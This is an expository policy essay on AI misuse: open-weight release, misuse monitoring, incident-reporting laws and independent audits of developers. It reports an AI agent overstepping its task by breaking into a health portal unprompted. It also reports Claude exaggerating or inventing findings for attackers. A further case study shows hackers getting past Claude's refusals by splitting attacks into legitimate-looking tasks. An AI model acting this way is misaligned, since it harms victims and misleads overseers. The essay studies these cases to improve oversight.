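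Suppose a software company needs four weeks to get access to a restricted model, six weeks to scan its code, eight weeks to write and test fixes, and six weeks for most customers to install them. The whole process takes 24 weeks, so a seven-month gap leaves about six weeks to spare. After three months, though, the company would have only begun writing fixes. Organisations that join late, such as the 150 that Anthropic added in June, have less time.

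Even publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users install the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on six recent releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A software company that fixes thousands of flaws but distributes the updates slowly may therefore help attackers for a while.

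This makes access controls less effective but not useless. Each new closed model gives trusted defenders another head start, and they can keep using stronger models than attackers can download. They benefit only if they can repair their systems as fast as new closed models are released.

### The case for and against open weights

Open weights have benefits that a restricted service can't fully provide. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without the risk that a supplier will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires direct access to weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. One long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a defender testing its own network would see similar savings. Competition from open models also puts pressure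 on the few companies with the best closed models.

Supporters of open-weight models point to their use in defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

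Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reports is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weak evidence that the model is harmless, because attackers rarely announce which tools they use and developers have no record of how a model is used on a private computer.

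The main argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a model's weights later if withholding them turns out to be a mistake, but can't take them back once they are published. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before releasing a model that could help kill thousands of people. Models that could help with hacking have larger benefits for defenders, so a total ban on releasing them is harder to justify, although a delay can still give software companies time to prepare.

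A national ban on releasing open weights is less effective because foreign developers can still release theirs. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind by Raschka's measure. If the United States had banned American companies from releasing open weights that day, criminals could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model, while American researchers and companies would have lost a domestic alternative. The United States can restrict chip sales to foreign developers or ban government offices from using their models, but neither measure removes copies already in circulation. An agreement between governments would be more effective, provided it covered the countries with the strongest open models.

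### Preparing society for models that spread

Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that policies should not rely only on controlling models, because the number of developers able to build a given model grows as costs fall. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. Overseeing every small developer would eventually be impractical and intrusive. Some developers would also release models without safeguards, and permissive countries would probably let them.

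The paper therefore recommends adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from AI capabilities once people have them. It compares this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. Its measures fall into three groups, which make a harmful use less likely, stop it from succeeding or limit the damage afterwards.

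Companies can make it harder for a gang to send false invoices to their finance officers by keeping staff contact details off public websites, and a credible threat of prosecution makes the attempt riskier. If an invoice still arrives, a company can avoid paying it by having a second employee approve every new supplier and by calling a known number to confirm changes of bank details. If the company pays anyway, a bank may be able to freeze the money, and insurance can keep the loss from ruining the company. These measures work just as well if the gang used an open-weight model or wrote the invoice by hand.

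Against hacking, the paper suggests better detection of intruders, AI tools for defenders, shared warnings, spare capacity in critical systems and plans for rapid repair. A hospital that can switch to a backup system, for example, may keep treating patients even if its main network fails. The Firefox experiment adds a specific priority, shortening the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

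Adaptation can also make open models safer. If companies repaired flaws within days, publishing a model that finds them would do less harm, and researchers could keep more of the benefits of open weights. But adaptation takes time and money, much of it spent by potential victims instead of the companies that release the models. It also works much better against fraud than against biological weapons, so restricting access is most valuable against those weapons and other threats that society cannot prepare for quickly.

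## Watching for misuse after release and reporting it

A developer that offers its model as a service can keep looking for misuse after release, so it can still catch a gang that looked like an ordinary customer at sign-up. But it has to inspect customers' conversations to do this, and then decide whom to tell about any misuse it finds.

### From a flag to a police report

Monitoring starts with automated flags. A classifier may flag a single request, such as one for ransomware, or another program may flag an account that sends requests faster than a person could type. These checks can finish after the user gets an answer, so they can compare days of activity.

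A human reviewer then reads the flagged material and decides whether it breaks the usage policy. If it does, the developer can restrict or close the account and look for others that the same people run. Offenders often come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had acted against it. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other models that generate video.

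Because offenders move between models, each developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes people who seemed to have used both the company's models and another American laboratory's in connection with a surveillance operation. Developers can help one another by sharing web addresses, malware samples and other traces, but they can also spread mistakes this way. If one company wrongly bans a security researcher and passes on the name, the researcher may lose access everywhere.

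The last step is to warn the victims or refer the case to the authorities. It is the hardest to reverse, because a developer can restore an account but can't undo a police visit.

### A hundred thousand flags a day

Because misuse is rare, reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

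- malicious requests flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- harmless requests flagged: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 99,999
- all flags: about 100,949

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 8,400 hours, a day's work for roughly 1,050 people on eight-hour shifts. Because flags also arrive at weekends, a company whose staff work five days a week would need nearly 1,500 reviewers.

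An error rate of 0.1% is realistic. Anthropic's production classifiers for weapons questions flagged about 0.05% of real traffic, a rate that would still produce 50,000 flags a day at this service.

A second, more thorough classifier can reduce the number of flags to review. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the mistaken ones, 855 correct and about 2,000 mistaken flags remain. Thirty reviewers could handle those, and about 30% of what they read would be real misuse. However, the service would miss 145 malicious requests a day instead of 50.

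Looking at accounts can help even more. For example, the 1,000 malicious requests might come from 20 accounts that send 50 each, while ten million honest users send ten each. If reviewers examined an account only after three flags in one day, they would see all 20 malicious accounts and, if false alarms were random, only about one honest account.

But a security consultant or a crime novelist may trigger false alarms every day, so reviewers would keep reading the same honest people's work. Criminals can also divide their requests among many accounts, or use somebody else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the account belonged to the company, an identity check would have found a legitimate business.

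### A hacking campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

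The group's operators chose the targets. Software built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords. Once inside, it sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept written records so that one operator could take over from another.

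People still approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to use it, and then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the group mainly contributed the software that connected them.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators misrepresented the work's purpose, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second, eventually led to their detection.

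Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and contacted the authorities and other companies. Banning accounts one at a time may alert the attackers, but leaving them open to learn more would have let the break-ins continue, so immediate bans were probably the better choice. The investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data, and the company afterwards improved its classifiers for detecting hacking.

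Monitoring detected the campaign, but only after the group had entered some organisations. Anthropic doesn't state when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. They also can't tell how much Claude added beyond what a well-funded group could have done with more staff. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

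A year later, Anthropic found the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

### What the threat reports count

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including a job scam, comment spam and covert political influence. OpenAI judged that four probably originated in China. By October the company was reporting that offenders mostly added AI to methods they already used. For instance, a scam network that seemed to be based in Cambodia tried to use AI to work faster and make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes several romance scams and other frauds alongside influence operations.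 OpenAI's summary of that report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that offenders usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, which gives other companies a chance to notice them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, from scams to biological misuse, and includes some of the company's own failures. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese security operation, then wrote it when the user tried again, naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another, Claude helped across many sessions without any intervention. Claude also refused requests for explicit profiling from two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but still built many of their surveillance tools. Hussain found the same weakness in ChatGPT.

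The report also shows that a ban can achieve little once the product is finished. One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards and can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's part in the development, but the platform still works because it runs on local computers with a local model.

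These reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not of how common misuse is, because they include only what the developer detected and chose to publish. Anthropic picked its cases for being notable or new, and states that they "aren't typical misuse". An X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is mostly fair, since outsiders can't see the accounts, but victims and security companies can sometimes confirm part of a story. For example, Microsoft had already described one of the Russian hacking methods in July.

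Trends are especially hard to interpret. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

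Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the sample may not represent all banned accounts, let alone the ones Anthropic missed. They conclude that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but this sample can't establish that.

The study is more useful for deciding what to look for. Of the 832 users, 69% sought help with developing hacking tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used the model to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 6.5% had the highest average risk score of any group. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although it used only 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its software let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques could therefore rank it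 too low.

In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models except one case of distillation. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been publicly available only since June, with an interruption, and skilled offenders may have escaped notice.

A developer could estimate how many malicious accounts it misses with a method ecologists use to count fish, which is to catch two samples and see how many fish appear in both. If classifiers find 60 malicious accounts, investigators find 50 by following outside tips, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The developer has found 80, so about 20 remain. This estimate is too low if the most skilled offenders avoid both methods, as they probably do, but readers would still learn more from it than from a list of successes.

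### When to tell the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Canada. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

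On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the German broadcaster DW, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI's letter doesn't describe ChatGPT helping with the attack, so the case matters mainly because a warning was missed.

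Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement from a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that OpenAI's leadership decided against it. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

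OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. It no longer expects a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers one. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She also reports that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system for catching banned users who return.

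The old standard for reporting users to the police was too strict. People who plan violence have no reason to give a chatbot a complete plan, so a company that waits for one will miss most of these people. But under a looser standard, companies also send the police to many people who would never have hurt anyone.

Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, it refers 50 accounts to police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, it refers 1,000, including four. The looser rule gives police a chance to prevent three more attacks but requires 950 more referrals, about 317 for each attack. If every referral led only to a short, careful conversation, most people would probably accept that. But OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turn up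 unannounced. Some users might also stop writing about violent thoughts, including people a chatbot could have directed to a helpline.

Human review intrudes on users' privacy even before anything is reported to the police. In the earlier example, reviewers would open about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, some of them about illness, marriage or work secrets. A developer can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the relevant passage, hiding the user's name until they confirm a violation and deleting mistaken flags soon afterwards. It can't delete everything quickly, though, because investigators need older records to reconstruct a campaign that lasted weeks.

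Referral also depends on the police protecting people. In the Malian case the customer was the state, and in the Chinese ones the users seemed to work for security agencies or their contractors. A rule that made developers report all suspicious political activity to the local authorities would help such governments find their critics. Referral rules should therefore cover specific dangers, such as a threat to someone's life, and allow a developer to refuse where the authorities are likely to abuse the information.

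OpenAI has promised more transparency about its referrals to the police. The most useful figures would be how many accounts it refers, how many of those referrals the police act on and how often they find a real danger. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether the new threshold for referral is better than the old one.

### Four sets of deadlines

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to refer a case to the police, but some laws require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. The deadlines below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's final text of SB 315, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

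| Rules | Who gets the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| EU code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

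In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. For example, criminals might release an unsupervised agent into a payment network, where it destroys $2 billion. The developer has good reason to suspect its model on March 4 and confirms this on March 10. The report would be due by March 7 in Illinois and by March 9 under the EU code. California's 15 days run from discovery, so the developer could argue that they start on March 10 and end on March 25. New York's wording gives two starting points joined by "or", so a company might claim the later one, though that would defeat the purpose of a 72-hour rule.

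Because a short deadline can produce a thin report, the EU code calls for reports in stages. The first may be incomplete, updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguard that failed. California, New York and Illinois require little more than the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies.

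Few incidents do qualify in those states. Their laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

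GTG-1002 would probably not count, because its operators approved the main steps and Anthropic reported no deaths or billion-dollar losses. Under the EU code, the break-ins could count as a serious cyber breach, and the developer would then have to file a first report within five days of learning of its model's role. None of the four sets of rules would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because the 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already qualify and the EU code covers harm that has occurred.

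Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the deadlines are set in a code that companies can choose whether to sign. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that companies offering high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

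The public will learn little from the American reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. New York will publish anonymous, combined information every year from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. Some secrecy is sensible until a flaw is fixed, but a summary a year or more later is too slow to help other companies recognise an attack. Regulators may pass reports to other government bodies sooner. A faster system would also warn other developers, with the victims' names removed.

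### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a developer can take to tell the victim. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on the public health insurance scheme. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was working on a health research task and nobody had told it to break in. Although this was not misuse, the victim depended on the developer for information just as it would have after a criminal attack.

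Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 84 days after the event, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), which adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the case public in late September, also said that no personal information seemed to be affected "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

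Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may also have been slow. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

Strict deadlines elsewhere might not have helped. The breach caused no reported death, injury or billion-dollar loss, so it would probably have fallen outside all three American state laws. The EU code's five-day deadline would have applied only if the breach was serious enough, and the five days would have started only when OpenAI knew that its model was involved. A company that rarely checks its records can meet such a deadline and still report a breach months after it happened. A better rule would also require developers to review their agents' activity within a set time.

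Another gap in the state laws is that their reporting sections require developers to tell officials but not victims. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require developers to tell victims too. A hospital that learns of a break-in within days can change its passwords and look for stolen files, which is more urgent than sending a regulator a complete report.

### Employees who report a danger

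Regulators can't check what a developer fails to report, but its employees sometimes can. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who work on critical safety incidents and report a serious catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In both states, these staff can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. In Illinois, they can also report to the state's emergency agency or call a hotline.

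Large developers in both states must also offer a channel for anonymous internal reports. In Illinois, the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform its directors, except any accused in the report, every quarter. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on other laws. The EU code lists a policy against retaliation and yearly reminders to staff about their protection among the signs of a healthy company.

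These protections are as narrow as the reporting duties. In California, an employee who believes that a company is hiding a catastrophic risk has a clear way to report it. The OpenAI reviewers who reportedly wanted to call the police about one dangerous user would get little protection from the same law, because a threat to a school is unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois preserves employees' rights under its general whistleblower law, which may cover more. A developer could let reviewers appeal to a senior safety officer when managers reject a referral, and record the reasons for the final decision.

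## Auditing the developers independently

Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal only some of what goes wrong at a developer. An outside auditor can look for the rest by comparing the company's public claims with its records, its systems and what its staff say.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose a developer promises to run a hacking classifier on every conversation, but later turns it off for a business partner, and nobody has to approve the decision. Testers using the public chatbot may find the classifier hard to evade, but they won't learn either fact. Somebody has to examine the company as well as the model to discover them.

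Most outside assessments so far have focused on what a model can do, and few have examined how its developer makes decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover both.

An accurate test of one product can still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The developer may run a riskier model that the tester never saw, or relax a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it when other software splits it into small tasks, as the GTG-1002 hackers' software did. A company that protects its public service well may also fail to secure its model weights.

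Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company governs itself. Hardware matters because records of computing use can reveal a training run that the company did not mention.

### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. For example, the scope might cover the misuse of all the company's models for hacking during one year, including models that only its own staff use. The report should list anything the scope leaves out and explain why.

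Next, the auditors need a standard to judge the company against, which can come from a law, an industry code or the company's own promises. Here the company has promised that an outside red team will test each new model, that a named executive will approve each release, and that a person will review every serious hacking flag within 24 hours.

The auditor needs access to confidential material, such as unredacted risk assessments, logs and several versions of each model. The auditor uses these to repeat some of the company's tests and to check that customers are using the version the red team examined. AISI could not complete that last check for GPT-5.5.

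To check the promise about flags, the auditor draws 60 at random and finds that reviewers handled six of them late. That is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%, so the company is breaking its promise fairly often. The auditor learns from the interviews that all six were late because they arrived at weekends, when only one reviewer was working.

The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors, but the auditor decides the conclusions and records any objections. The board gets the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a summary of the scope, the conclusions and how thorough the audit was.

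The company hires more weekend staff, and a few months later the auditor draws a new sample to see whether this worked. Even a good result can go out of date within days if the company changes a model or a filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should state the conditions it depends on and lapse, or drop to a lower grade, when one of them changes.

### Four levels of assurance

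Audits differ greatly in how much they check, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems |
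| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal records, sampled logs, interviews across departments | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
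| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several separate teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The developer that promised to run a classifier on every conversation would face a different check at each level. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy, try the product and mostly take the company's word for the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would also sample the logs, interview engineers and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor would monitor every deployment continuously and could demand to see any exception. An AAL-4 auditor would also check the hardware that produced the logs, in case the company had forged them.

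Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The second group could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 audits to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

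A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. People who see "audited to level 3" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety grade.

Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from mandatory audits. The proposal concentrates on companies that keep their models' weights private. An auditor can check how a company tested an open-weight model before release, but not how people use copies of it.

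### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text of SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and the audit requirement would apply to it from April 1.

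The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The Illinois Act limits the audit to Section 10, although a law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. Section 10 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would look at incidents mainly through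 the framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

A framework under the Act deals with catastrophic risk, so an auditor has no duty to check how well the company stops romance scams or fake invoices. Brundage and colleagues would include fraud and intimate imagery in an audit.

Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The report, signed by the lead auditor, must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

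The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to get one sometimes, though the Act doesn't explain how.

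It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer could hire its auditor in January 2028 and receive the report many months later, and the 30 days would begin only then. A fixed date for the first report would be an easy improvement.

### What California, New York and the EU ask for instead

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in California or New York law. California requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved before a release, but a developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

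Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another legal summary, describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. In California and New York, a false claim about safeguards is already illegal, but the state has to find out that it is false, perhaps from an employee's report or an incident. Illinois adds an independent auditor to check developers' claims.

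The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring independent audits than California's law does. Companies that sign it must get independent evaluations of their riskiest models, provided they can find qualified evaluators. But these evaluations cover the model's risks, and the code doesn't require anyone to check the company's whole safety organisation. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

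Illinois's rule may have effects outside the state, since a developer will probably prepare one report for all its customers. But the draft federal bill of June 2026 could suspend the rule. If a federal law instead required equivalent audits and incident reporting, Illinois could accept compliance with that law in place of compliance with its own rule.

### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it, even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but critical report would make the developer 40 percentage points more likely to switch auditors, it would cost the auditor an expected $2 million in fees.

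If a falsely favourable report had a 5% chance of being discovered, a purely selfish auditor who would lose $2 million by being honest would stay honest only if the penalty exceeded $40 million, because 5% of $40 million is $2 million. If a second team repeated enough of the work to raise the chance to 20%, the penalty would only have to exceed $10 million. If somebody other than the developer chose the auditor, the developer could not punish honesty, and the auditor would not lose the $2 million.

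Illinois's ban on payment that depends on the audit's result doesn't solve this problem, because the developer still decides whom to hire next year. The Act doesn't require auditors to rotate, or people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

Financial auditing has tighter rules and still has trouble with conflicts of interest. A client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a financial auditor's fees typically raises concern. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be many more large frontier developers than that.

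Assessors depend on developers for access as well as money. An assessor who publishes harsh findings may lose early access to the next model, which can matter more to a research group than the fee. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of auditing methods, treats independence as a matter of degree. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, a safety research group near the independent end, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence.

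### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is experimental evidence on what happens when a regulator changes these incentives, though it comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year.

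Plants in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost an estimated 40,000. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them at random into a new system with four changes:

- a random draw decided which auditor each plant got;
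- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning;
- in the second year, the more accurate auditors earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

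Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, which had the most to fear from the regulator. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network that the trial's authors belong to, reports a 28% reduction. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice.

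Under the old system, Gujarat certified its auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and could disqualify those who cheated. Illinois has none of these safeguards. If they failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat, a ban on financial interests and result-based fees may well fail in Illinois too.

### How far the result transfers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries. They introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and re-checks are weak if a reputation for leniency still wins customers.

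The lesson about incentives should apply to AI, because a developer that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, as a textile mill could. Re-checks are harder to copy, because two experts can honestly disagree about whether a company's safety culture is adequate, while two teams that measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar numbers. Re-checkers could still repeat the parts of an audit that have definite answers, such as whether the classifier ran on all traffic or how many flags reviewers handled late.

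The small number of developers also makes random re-checks less reliable. A Gujarat auditor with ten plants made 30 visits a year. If each visit had a 20% chance of being re-checked, the auditor had about a 0.1% chance of going a year without a re-check. An AI auditor might do one large audit a year, and at the same rate would have a 33% chance of going five years without one. It would be better to re-check part of every AI audit.

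Random assignment would also have to account for auditors' expertise, since a draw could send hacking specialists to a company whose main danger is biological. To avoid this, a regulator could draw from a short list of qualified teams, or appoint a lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire specialists.

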